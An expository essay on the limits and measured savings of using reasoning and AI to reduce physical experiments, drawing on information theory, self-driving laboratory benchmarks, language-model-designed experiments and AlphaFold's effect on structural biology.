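### The value of prior knowledge

A reasoner who thinks some answers more likely than others can try those first and finish sooner on average. The saving depends on the entropy of the reasoner's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty invented by Claude Shannon. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

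Dagan, Filmus and colleagues explain in *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) that any strategy using yes-or-no questions needs at least *H* questions on average, and that the best strategy needs fewer than *H* + 1.

For 1,000 equally likely answers, *H* is about 10. If one answer instead has a probability of 90 per cent and the other 999 share the remaining 10 per cent equally, *H* falls to about 1.5. The reasoner can test the most likely answer first and, if it is wrong, find the right one by repeatedly halving the list of the others. This takes one test nine times in ten and about 11 otherwise, or about two on average.

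This knowledge does not improve the guarantee, because an unlucky reasoner still needs 11 tests. It would improve the guarantee only if it ruled out some answers completely. Prior beliefs can also be wrong. A strategy designed around a set of beliefs takes roughly log₂(1/*p*) tests to reach an answer the reasoner gave probability *p*. An inventor who gave the right answer a one-in-a-million chance would need about 20 tests to find it, twice as many as someone who began with no opinion about the 1,000 answers. An inventor who gave it no chance might never look for it.

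These results also assume that the reasoner can ask suitable questions. Dagan and colleagues show that two simple kinds are enough if the answers have a natural order, such as from smallest to largest. The reasoner can ask whether the right answer comes before a given point, or whether it is one particular answer. Inventors usually have to finish with a question of the second kind, because they want to see the actual design work. *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* (2010) proves that the average number of questions stays between *H* and *H* + 1 even if the last one must confirm the right answer by naming it.

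### What analysis cannot add

A reasoner might hope to avoid new tests by analysing old results more thoroughly. The data-processing inequality limits how far this can go. Let *W* be the unknown fact, *X* the data about it, and *Y* any conclusion that someone draws from the data. Then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I*, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The conclusion can never contain more information about the fact than the data did. For the inequality to apply to a real thinker, *X* has to include everything that the thinker already knows, including the laws of physics.

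For example, Duraisamy points out that records mostly show which things occur together. If two genes are always active at the same times, more records will not show which one switches on the other. A biologist has to suppress one gene and see whether the other still becomes active.

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) calculated how many such experiments a scientist would need to find all the causal links among *N* variables. In the worst case, it takes *N* − 1 experiments if each can change only one variable, but about log₂(*N*) + 1 if each can change many variables independently. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 experiments compared with 10.

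The second method works because a scientist can learn the direction of a link between two variables from an experiment that changes one and leaves the other alone. Ten experiments allow 1,024 patterns of changing a variable or leaving it alone. Each of the 1,000 variables can therefore have its own pattern, so for every pair, at least one experiment changes one variable and not the other.

Here a better plan reduces the number of experiments a hundredfold, although no plan eliminates the need for them. However, Eberhardt and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two of the others, that no effect feeds back to its cause, and that each experiment produces enough data to rule out chance. Feedback is common in living cells, so biologists will probably need more than 10 experiments.

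The data-processing inequality is limited too, because it doesn't account for the effort of thinking. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by learning only from games against itself. In Shannon's theory, its skill contains no new information, because the rules of chess and the learning procedure already determined the result. But nobody could have played that well just by reading the rules. Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information that is new to a thinker with limited computing power.

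In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 32 cells, each either on or off, after four steps of a simple rule, with some of the starting cells hidden. Training reduced the models' uncertainty until it settled at the number of hidden bits, and further computation could not replace the missing facts. The computation needed to reach that point grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

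A chemist who knows the relevant physical laws and exactly what is in a flask is in a position like AlphaZero's. If the flask contains an unknown impurity, like the phosphorus in the silicon, the chemist is more like the model with hidden cells.

### More tests in fewer rounds

Using the fewest tests may not take the least time. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 heat settings for a process that fails below some threshold and works at or above it, and knows that the highest setting works. Testing the middle setting shows which half contains the threshold. Repeating this finds the threshold in 10 tests, but each test depends on the result of the last, so they take 10 rounds.

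If there is time for only one round, the engineer must test the lowest 999 settings at once. With two rounds, 62 tests are enough. The first 31, evenly spaced, divide the settings into 32 blocks of at most 32, and the other 31 find the threshold within the right block. The table gives the number of tests that guarantees an answer and the total time, assuming that each round takes four weeks regardless of how many tests it contains.

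| Rounds | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 4 weeks |
| 2 | 62 | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 27 | 12 weeks |
| 5 | 15 | 20 weeks |
| 10 | 10 | 40 weeks |

*Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) shows that searching an ordered list of *n* items in *k* rounds takes a number of tests roughly proportional to *k* × *n*^(1/*k*). Adding a second round saves far more tests than adding any later one.

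A laboratory that can run 31 tests at once would therefore finish in a fifth of the time taken by the strategy that uses the fewest tests. An AI limited to one test at a time would need all 10 rounds, however fast it thought, unless it already knew something about where the threshold was.

Several practical problems have this structure, such as finding the load at which a beam breaks or the point where a signal disappears in a chain of components. Drug dosing problems often do not, because a high dose can be as useless as a low one. The engineer also needs enough material for every test, and breaking 62 beams may cost more than waiting.

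Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, found almost the same trade in the search for causes. They give the example of a research institute where technicians can run several experiments at once but must meet with the scientists before each new batch. If *n* variables form a chain and each experiment changes only one, a plan fixed in advance can require a number of experiments proportional to *n*, while a plan that adapts after each result needs a number proportional only to log *n*. With *r* rounds, a plan can require about *r* × *n*^(1/*r*) times the minimum number of experiments needed to confirm a correct answer, and in the worst case no plan can do better.

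### Searching without a clue

Intelligence helps much less if each test can reveal only whether one setting works. Suppose exactly one setting among 1,000 works, and nothing known beforehand favours any setting over another. Each failure eliminates only one, so finding the setting that works takes about 500 tests on average, whatever order the settings are tried in.

Extra rounds do not help much either. Testing all 1,000 settings at once takes 1,000 tests. Testing half of them, and the rest only if the first half fails, takes 750 on average. Brânzei and colleagues prove that the lowest possible average for *n* settings in *k* rounds is within one test of *n*(*k* + 1)/(2*k*), so even unlimited rounds save only about half the tests on average.

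The formula log *M* ÷ log *k* gives a minimum of 10 tests, but the searcher can reach that minimum only if each test splits the remaining possibilities about evenly. The first test here almost always fails, so its result provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a test that splits the settings in half.

If an expert can rule out 900 of the 1,000 settings, the blind search takes about 50 tests instead of about 500. Ruling out the same share of settings shortens the search for a threshold only from 10 tests to seven. Better reasoning can therefore save the most tests where blind search is slowest, provided that something in the existing data separates the good settings from the bad.

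A combination lock is designed to be a problem of this kind. Chemists looking for a molecule to block a poorly understood protein may start with a similar problem, but it seldom stays that hard for long. Similar molecules often behave similarly, so a failed test gives chemists evidence about related molecules, and a weak success helps them choose what to test next. They can sometimes also test many molecules in one mixture. Usually, more than one molecule would work. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, testing them in random order takes about 91 tests on average to find one.

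### Hit rates

Designers who make a batch of candidates often care about finding at least one that works. If each has a probability *p* of working, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, they need

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Hit rate | Tests for a 95 per cent chance of a success |
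|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 16 per cent | 18 |
| 50 per cent | 5 |

Raising the hit rate from 0.1 to 16 per cent thus cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 166, but it might not cut the number of rounds. A laboratory with enough robots to test 3,000 designs at once needs one round at either hit rate, while one that can make only 20 at a time needs 150 rounds at the lower rate and one at the higher.

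The assumption of independence is often doubtful, because designs from the same computer model can share a mistake. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about a target, so that all its designs fail. If the model is right, each design has a 20 per cent chance of working. The average hit rate is still 16 per cent, but 18 tests now have only about a 79 per cent chance of producing a success. No number of designs from this model could raise the chance above 80 per cent. The designers would do better to use a second model with different weaknesses.

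### Proving that failures are rare

The same equation applies to proving reliability, with failures in place of successes. To be 95 per cent confident that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need roughly 3,000 uses without a failure. A single failure along the way raises that number to about 4,700. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

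The number grows in proportion to the standard required. To show in this way that a drug causes a certain harm in fewer than one patient in 10,000, a company would have to give it to about 30,000 people without seeing the harm once.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed, but only if it is about failures. Suppose engineers are 80 per cent sure that a design is sound and will practically never fail, and think that otherwise it has a hidden flaw that would make it fail once in 1,000 uses. About 1,560 trials without a failure would then make them 95 per cent sure that it is sound, roughly half as many as the usual rule requires. A cleverer engineer might reach the initial 80 per cent by analysis, or work out what the flaw would be and test for it directly. Testing for the flaw directly could replace thousands of trials with a few.

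### The cost of noise

Most measurements vary a little when repeated. If the errors are independent, averaging *m* measurements divides the typical error by √*m*. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many measurements, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many.

Clinical trials are large partly because patients vary. Suppose patients' blood pressure readings typically differ from the average by 15 units. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that lowers blood pressure by five units, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 140 patients in each of two groups. For a drug that lowers it by 2.5 units, they need about 565. Better analysis can remove some of the variation, for example by allowing for each patient's age and earlier readings, but not variation that nothing in the records predicts.

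Noise also makes yes-or-no tests less informative. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so reliably finding one answer among 1,000 takes at least about 19 tests instead of 10. If the test is right only 60 per cent of the time, it provides at most 0.03 bits, and the search takes more than 340 tests.

*On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) showed that using early results to choose later measurements does not, in general, overcome noise. In the paper's setting, a researcher measures a long list of unknown numbers, most of them zero. Each measurement gives a weighted sum of the numbers plus random noise, and the researcher chooses the weights. The researcher can pick all the weights at random in advance, or start with broad measurements and then concentrate on the parts of the list where the non-zero numbers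 seem to be.

For the hardest lists, the second strategy is barely better than the first. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that the average squared error cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/*m*, whatever strategy and however much computing the researcher uses. The best strategy can beat random weights by at most a logarithmic factor. In these lists the non-zero numbers are so faint that the researcher uses up all the measurements locating them.

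If the non-zero numbers are large, the researcher can find them early and use the remaining measurements on them, which greatly improves the result. Searching for a few genes with strong effects on a disease is more like this case, while searching for hundreds of genes with tiny effects is more like the hard one. In the hard case, building a more precise instrument is often better, because halving the noise in each measurement achieves as much as taking four times as many measurements.

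### How much the existing data contain

These formulas need numbers that real inventors rarely have. In the game of twenty questions, the players know the possible answers and how likely each one is, but nobody can write down such a list for the next battery or cancer drug.

The lower and upper bounds are very far apart. Chemists often estimate that about 10⁶⁰ molecules are small enough to be ordinary drugs. Choosing one of them takes about 200 bits of information, so 200 yes-or-no tests would be enough if each could eliminate half of the remaining molecules. A measurement with many possible results, such as an X-ray image of a protein bound to a drug, can provide far more than one bit, which lowers the minimum further. A blind search for a single good molecule would take about 5 × 10⁵⁹ tests on average. Drug companies typically make hundreds or thousands of molecules in a project, which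 is far closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. These bounds don't determine whether a better reasoner could manage with 20.

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about materials. Without doing experiments, nobody can know how a real material's properties depend on its recipe, or predict how fast a search for the best recipe will succeed. Researchers have to measure the savings instead, and the median across the studies reviewed in the paper was sixfold.

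*Return on Experiment* (2026), by a group of chemists, proposes measuring the information an experiment provides. It divides how much the experiment reduces a model's uncertainty by the experiment's cost, including computing. A failed reaction can score well if it shows where the useful recipes end. But a better model might learn more from the same reaction, so the score depends on the model and does not measure how much information the reaction contained.

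As evidence, past research has the same limitation. Solving a problem with old data shows that the data contained enough information, but decades of failed attempts don't show that the information is missing, because scientists may have overlooked it. To show that it is missing, someone has to find two different answers that fit everything already known equally well.

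## Controlled comparisons in automated laboratories

Researchers measure how many experiments better choices can save by searching for the best recipe twice, once with an algorithm choosing the experiments and once with a simpler method. They then compare how many experiments each search takes to reach the same result. Much of this work happens in self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out.

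### How Bayesian optimisation works

Almost all of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, the method behind the Google cookies. It has four steps:

1. Run a few starting tests, often at random settings.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every untested recipe, the model gives a predicted result and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Score the untested recipes by how much each might improve on the best result so far.
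4. Test the recipe with the highest score, add the result to the data, and go back to step 2.

The usual model, called a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes give similar results. A reaction's yield at 100°C is therefore good evidence about its yield at 102°C and much weaker evidence about its yield at 150°C. The program estimates from the data how quickly results become less similar as recipes differ more.

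A common score is the expected improvement:

(*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*) ÷ *σ*

Here *b* is the best result so far, *μ* is the predicted result for an untested recipe, and *σ* is the uncertainty of the prediction. Φ(*z*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 70 per cent.

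| Untested recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 65 | 15 | 3.8 |
| C | 60 | 2 | almost 0 |

Recipe A will probably beat the record, but only by a little. B will probably fall short, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of beating the record and could beat it by a lot, so the program tests B. If B does badly, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and becomes more certain about them, and the program may well test A next.

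The formula does not refer to chemistry. The program uses settings and scores, plus any information its users provide about the ingredients. It cannot propose an ingredient outside its list.

### What the sixfold saving means

The standard measure of success is the acceleration factor, the number of tests the reference method needs to reach a result divided by the number the algorithm needs to reach the same result. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies with 63 comparisons and found a median acceleration factor of six, based on 33 values between 1.3 and 100. If each test must wait for the previous result, a factor of six reduces 60 rounds of testing to 10.

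The table breaks the 33 factors down by the source of the data and by the number of variables in the problem.

| Comparisons | Number | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 6 |
| New physical tests | 7 | 18 |
| Replays of old experiments | 19 | 5 |
| Computer models | 7 | 7.4 |
| One to three variables | 7 | 2.5 |
| Four variables | 13 | 10 |
| Five to ten variables | 13 | 7.4 |

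In 25 of the 33 cases, the reference method picked its tests at random or spread them evenly over the possible settings, which few scientists do. Another six cases compared one algorithm with another, and only two involved human choices. Those two have a factor of 1.3, the lowest in the list. In one of them, a search for battery electrolytes, the entry seems to mean that random choice needed slightly fewer tests than a person did, so human judgement is not always harder to beat than random choice.

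Most of the factors come from replays. In a replay, researchers take a table of finished experiments and let the algorithm uncover one entry at a time, as if it were running the test. This requires no new experiments, and the researchers already know which entry is best. But the algorithm can only pick recipes that somebody has already tried, and any error in a recorded result stays the same each time the algorithm looks it up. The factor of 100 comes from a search of this sort for better metal films. Both methods sampled simulated films from a model fitted to real measurements, and the algorithm needed 100 steps to match what random sampling achieved in 10,000.

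The seven physical comparisons have a higher median, but one seems to have used old data, and some of the factors depend heavily on how the researchers counted. In a study of quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), a laboratory ran 150 evenly spread tests and used the results to train its algorithm. The algorithm then beat the best of those results within four more tests. The listed factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by four, but the algorithm needed the first 150 tests for its training.

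The factor also depends on the target. An experiment on 3D-printed structures appears in the list twice, with a factor of 18 when the target is the best structure the reference method found and 56 when it is the best one the algorithm found. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the factor kept rising until the algorithm reached the best possible result, so a more demanding target makes the algorithm look better.

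Laboratories also tend to leave out of their counts the tests they ran while preparing for the search. Before the search, someone has to decide which ingredients to include and how far each setting may vary. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* describes chemists basing these decisions on conditions that worked for similar reactions, an understanding of the mechanism, and intuition. Suppose this preparation takes 40 tests, after which an algorithm needs 10 and random choice needs 60. The acceleration factor for the search is six, but the whole project takes 50 tests instead of 100, so it is only twice as fast.

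Selective publication may raise the median further. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 self-driving laboratory studies, and only about 40 per cent reported a comparison. A team whose algorithm did no better than chance has little reason to publish that result.

According to the review, the factor tends to rise with the number of variables. This makes sense, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with each added variable, and random sampling does not use patterns in the results. However, the medians in the table rise only between the first two groups. Problems with five to ten variables show no larger saving than those with four, although the groups are small and differ in many other ways.

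An algorithm that finds a good recipe sooner may not find a much better one in the end. Adesiji and colleagues also compared each method's best result after the same number of tests. On the property the researchers wanted to improve, the algorithm's best result was never more than about twice as good as random sampling's. For the 3D-printed structures, it was only 10 to 20 per cent better. The advantage was greatest after about 10 to 20 tests per variable and then shrank.

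### Chemists against an algorithm

Benjamin Shields, Abigail Doyle and colleagues at Princeton University compared Bayesian optimisation with people who knew the subject. They chose a reaction used in making an experimental drug. It relies on a palladium catalyst and a ligand, a molecule that attaches to the catalyst and changes how it behaves. Before the comparison, the team ran the reaction with every combination of 12 ligands, four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations, a total of 1,728 reactions.

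Fifty expert chemists and engineers then played an online game in which they chose reactions and saw the real yields. Each could try up to 100 reactions, and the algorithm played the same game 50 times. In the first five reactions the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher on average, but by the fifteenth the algorithm had overtaken them. It always reached a yield above 99 per cent within its 100 reactions. Within 50 reactions it found the best combination, which none of the chemists found.

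The chemists led at first because they could use what they knew, while the algorithm had to start with random choices. But their knowledge may later have held them back. In the study's *Peer Review File*, one referee noted that the chemists tended to avoid unfamiliar ligands even when the data might have pointed towards them.

Another referee opposed publication. The players had started from different reactions, so some may have had more helpful initial results. According to the first draft, about half the players came within 1 per cent of the best yield, and the referee doubted that such a small difference was larger than the measurement error. The referee also pointed out that a laboratory able to run all 1,728 reactions does not need an algorithm to choose among them. Chemists had also used their expertise to choose the ligands and the ranges of temperature and concentration, so the algorithm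 benefited from human knowledge before it started.

The published paper added two other reactions that the team had optimised in the laboratory. The main result is still believable, but it is about searching a list that experts had drawn up. In Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021), Shields explains that he tried to let the software's users add what they know about a reaction, because human expertise will always be valuable in some cases.

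The first draft also reported that the algorithm used its tests more efficiently when it ran fewer at a time, which is the usual tradeoff between the number of tests and the number of rounds.

Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, set a much easier problem, which was to find the best temperature for making a material. Temperature was the only variable, and mathematical functions replaced real experiments. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials, while the algorithm needed ten. But the algorithm had a well-chosen scoring rule and settings, and someone working with a new material would not know beforehand which ones to choose. One would also expect a small gain with a single variable, because people can plot the results on paper and see where the peak is likely to be, which they cannot do with five variables.

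Some real projects have reported impressive results without a comparison of this kind. Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes*, searched for good conditions for four starting materials. They converted more than 80 per cent of each in 23 experiments, which covered about 0.2 per cent of the possible combinations. Without a second search by another method, it is hard to tell how much the algorithm contributed. If one combination in ten gave a good result, for example, random choice might have done nearly as well.

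*The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of computer methods in chemistry, mentions a project in which an algorithm looked for conditions that would work for many different molecules. The algorithm roughly doubled the average yield that experts had reached over several years. The experts worked earlier and probably under different constraints, so this is weaker evidence than a contest with equal resources, but it is a better guide to practical value than a comparison with random choice.

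### Starting from a simulation

An algorithm can also begin with a calculation of what will probably work. Gongora, Snapp and colleagues tried this in *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* (2021), with a robotic system that 3D-prints small plastic structures and crushes them. Each structure is a ring of hollow columns, and the designer can vary their number, radius, thickness and twist.

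The goal was to find the most resilient structure, the one that could store the most energy and still spring back. The team first estimated resilience by finite element analysis, which simulates an object by dividing it into small pieces and calculating how each one deforms. The algorithm used these estimates as its starting predictions, so it only had to learn where the simulation was wrong.

Gongora and colleagues ran three searches with the simulation and three without, each with 30 tests. After three tests, the designs from the searches with the simulation were about 71 per cent more resilient. After 10 tests, the designs from the searches without it were still 28 per cent less resilient. After 30, there was no statistically significant difference. The simulation saved about nine-tenths of the tests, and the same share of rounds, because the robot tested structures one after another.

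In computer trials, errors of about 10 per cent in the simulation's estimates made little difference. Larger errors slowed the search, especially when the simulation overestimated how well designs would perform, perhaps because the algorithm then wasted tests on designs that looked much better than they were.

The team next tried to improve toughness, the total energy a structure absorbs while being crushed. Toughness depends on how the plastic bends permanently, breaks and presses against itself, and the simulation did not capture these effects. Across 600 designs, there was practically no correlation between the simulated energy and the measured toughness. Computer trials suggested that using the simulation in the same way would save no tests.

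The researchers also used the simulation to predict which designs would be too strong, because such a structure can pass a dangerous force to whatever it is protecting. They steered the algorithm away from these designs, which removed about 9 per cent of the possibilities. They then used the predicted strength to convert the measurements into a form with smoother patterns, which the algorithm could learn more easily. With both changes, the algorithm found structures that performed about 15 per cent better than those from ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

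This is one of the clearest laboratory examples of thinking replacing tests. With the same robot, plastic and algorithm, simulation cut the number of tests tenfold for one property and not at all for the other, depending on whether it included the relevant physics. But the team could check this only because it already had measurements of 600 designs, each tested three times. Without such data, an engineer would have had to judge from theory when to trust the simulation. A good engineer would probably have doubted it for toughness, because it left out breakage.

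### Language models choosing experiments

Language models may combine the chemists' advantage with the algorithm's, since they are trained on a large amount of chemistry and can also process many results. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) describes an early trial in which GPT-4 chose reaction conditions from tables of completed experiments. GPT-4 scored higher than standard Bayesian optimisation, although according to the paper, part of the difference may come from how the two methods balanced trying new options against improving known ones. GPT-4 may also have been trained on published results for these reactions, which would make its knowledge look more general than it was.

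The protein project at Ginkgo Bioworks used real experiments on a much larger scale. GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures and received the results before designing the next.

| Round | Mixtures | What GPT-5 had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | General knowledge only |
| 2 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 3,586 | Some new ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a paper describing the cheapest known mixture, and better DNA and cell extract |
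| 5 | 4,244 | Much the same as in round 4 |
| 6 | 7,809 | A new method of selecting its designs |

These add up to about 1,500 fewer than the project's stated total. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous best, and made 27 per cent more protein per litre.

Smith and colleagues compared this with the published figure for the earlier mixture rather than with a second search on the same robots, so nobody can say how many tests GPT-5 saved. With nearly 5,000 mixtures in an average round, Bayesian optimisation or a good biochemist with the same equipment might have done as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also calls the project's limitations significant.

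The largest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 had new tools and a description of the best known mixture, and the staff had improved both the DNA and the cell extract. Any of these changes could have caused much of the gain.

Some of the saving also came from amounts that GPT-5 did not choose. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the earlier mixture. Under the project's procedure, the robots added a fixed amount of each to every reaction, less than the earlier recipe used. On the project's own cost figures, these smaller amounts account for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the saving per gram. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that gave a high yield with less extract and DNA.

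There is better evidence that GPT-5's background knowledge was useful. Before it saw the paper on the earlier mixture, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that mixture relied on, including ribose and potassium phosphate. It proposed more than 20 additions to the list, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation cannot propose additions, because it only searches the list it is given.

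Judging the designs in advance was harder. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and graded each design before the robots tested it. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high grades and others from designs with low grades, and the designs kept improving in two later rounds without grading. So more reasoning about which designs looked promising did not clearly make the tests more productive.

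OpenAI says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove that bottleneck. Rounds of experiments as large as Ginkgo's are practical for small, quick reactions, but a company developing a jet engine could not build thousands of versions at once.

Advice from a language model may also be of limited use to people doing the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks. The difference between the groups was not significant, with 5.2 per cent of those with language models completing the set and 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a useful benefit. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that novices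 with the models had about 1.4 times as many successes, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

### Measuring a more capable reasoner

All these experiments tested reasoners of limited ability, so they cannot show how many tests a far better reasoner would need. In the chemists' game, picking reactions at random would take about 865 tests on average to find the single best combination. The algorithm needed no more than 50, about 17 times fewer. A reasoner that could predict every yield would need only one test, to confirm its answer. That leaves room for up to another fiftyfold improvement, but the game does not show how much of it better reasoning could achieve.

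The resilience experiment suggests that a good simulation can sometimes remove the need for nearly all physical tests. In computer trials, the algorithm with such a simulation typically found the best structure in two tests, so even a superhuman designer could hardly reduce the number further. Better thinking may save more tests when optimising toughness. Gongora and colleagues say that predicting toughness would require better models of the material and painstaking calculations of how its parts touch. A more capable engineer might manage this, perhaps after measuring a few samples of the plastic, and toughness would then become as easy to optimise as resilience.

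A fixed list of options can hide some of the benefits of intelligence. Nobody in the chemists' game could suggest a different catalyst or another way to make the drug, although a clever chemist might have done so. A better plan could remove a whole series of tests, but the acceleration factor would not include the tests avoided.

However, researchers choose problems that suit these methods. The tests are cheap and quick, a single number shows which result is better, and the range of settings being searched is already known to include good ones. Adesiji and colleagues found in simulations that a search takes longer when good results are confined to a narrow range, and that measurement noise does the most harm in those cases. Developing a new kind of engine or drug may involve several of these difficulties at once, so a sixfold reduction in experiments on metal films or 3D-printed plastic is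 a poor basis for predicting a similar reduction there.

A more direct experiment would give increasingly capable AI models the same unfamiliar problem, with the same equipment and the same number of tests per round, and let them propose new ingredients or measurements. Researchers could count the rounds each model needed to solve it. If better models kept needing fewer rounds, reasoning would still be a limit. If the number levelled off while the models kept improving at other scientific work, that would suggest that the main constraint had become the missing information or the equipment for obtaining it.

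## What happened to laboratory work after AlphaFold

The laboratory comparisons each covered one narrow search, but the release of AlphaFold 2 in July 2021 changed what a whole field knew before running an experiment. It gave biologists predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins, each of which might have taken months or years to find by experiment. If better prediction reduces physical work, the effect should be visible in structural biology, the study of these shapes.

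### How scientists find a protein's structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A protein structure describes that shape by giving the positions of the atoms. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but for decades they could not reliably calculate the shape from that order.

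Most known protein structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers get cells to produce the protein, which they then purify and grow into a crystal. They fire X-rays at the crystal and work out which arrangement of atoms would produce the scattering pattern they observe. In cryo-electron microscopy, the main alternative, they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images into a three-dimensional map.

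These methods often fail before they produce a structure. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes a large American programme that obtained structures for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected. Each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000.

### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold 2, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acids and from similar proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other that preserves the fit, so positions that change together are probably close together. The program uses these patterns to assemble the shape and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

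The main test of such programs is CASP (the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Contestants predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so they cannot look up the answers. The score, out of 100, reflects how many amino acids are close enough to their experimental positions, and the assessors regard 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that the winners' average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

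This success depended on much earlier laboratory work. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures released before the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from the early 1970s. The archive now has about 130,000 distinct protein structures. Hill and Stein give a rough figure of $100,000 per structure, so determining them all again would cost about $13 billion.

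### The number of experiments stayed almost the same

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later it extended the collection to more than 200 million. The economists Hill and Stein treat the release as a natural experiment, an outside event whose effects researchers can study by comparing outcomes before and after it, or between groups it affected differently.

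The researchers first counted the experimental structures that laboratories deposited in the archive between the beginning of 2017 and March 2024. They excluded Covid proteins and counted each batch of near-identical structures once, which left 61,638. After AlphaFold's release, laboratories deposited structures at the same rate as before, or perhaps slightly faster. They also published about as many papers on new structures as before, including in the leading journals *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

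More than 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data that researchers collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Researchers also did not move far towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since the average confidence score for the proteins they chose fell by only about one point.

The review *Cryo-EM* (2026) reports that X-ray deposits have stayed at about 10,000 a year since 2015, apart from a slight rise in 2020 due to Covid, so growth in microscopy has not hidden a fall in crystallography. Microscopy deposits reached about 7,200 in 2025 and are still growing. Neither method shows the sharp fall we would expect if predictions had replaced most experiments. However, this part of the study compares the field with its own past, so it cannot show how many structures laboratories would have deposited without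 AlphaFold.

### Why laboratories kept doing experiments

Even before AlphaFold, researchers usually had a good idea of a protein's overall shape when they began an experiment. Two proteins that share more than 30 per cent of their amino acid sequence almost always fold in the same way. In Hill and Stein's sample, 87 per cent of the new structures had a relative in the archive that was at least that similar, and the typical new structure shared 95 per cent of its sequence with one already there. Researchers must therefore have done most of these experiments for some purpose other than finding the overall shape.

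One purpose of experiments is to get the details right. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with experimental data for 102 crystal structures. In the parts that AlphaFold had predicted with very high confidence, the predicted position of each amino acid's central carbon atom differed from its position in the crystal by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than half the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. About 10 per cent of these atoms were more than 2 ångströms out of place.

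Some difference is normal, because the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of such experimental structures and found differences about half as large. So the predictions were very good on average, but a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in a protein could not assume that every atom around it was in the right place.

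AlphaFold 2's predictions also leave out ligands (molecules that attach to a protein, as most drugs do), the chemical changes that cells make to proteins, and conditions such as the acidity of the surrounding liquid. Any of these can change a protein's shape. A company that wants to know how a new drug fits into its target protein needs a structure of the two together, and it may need another for each new version of the drug.

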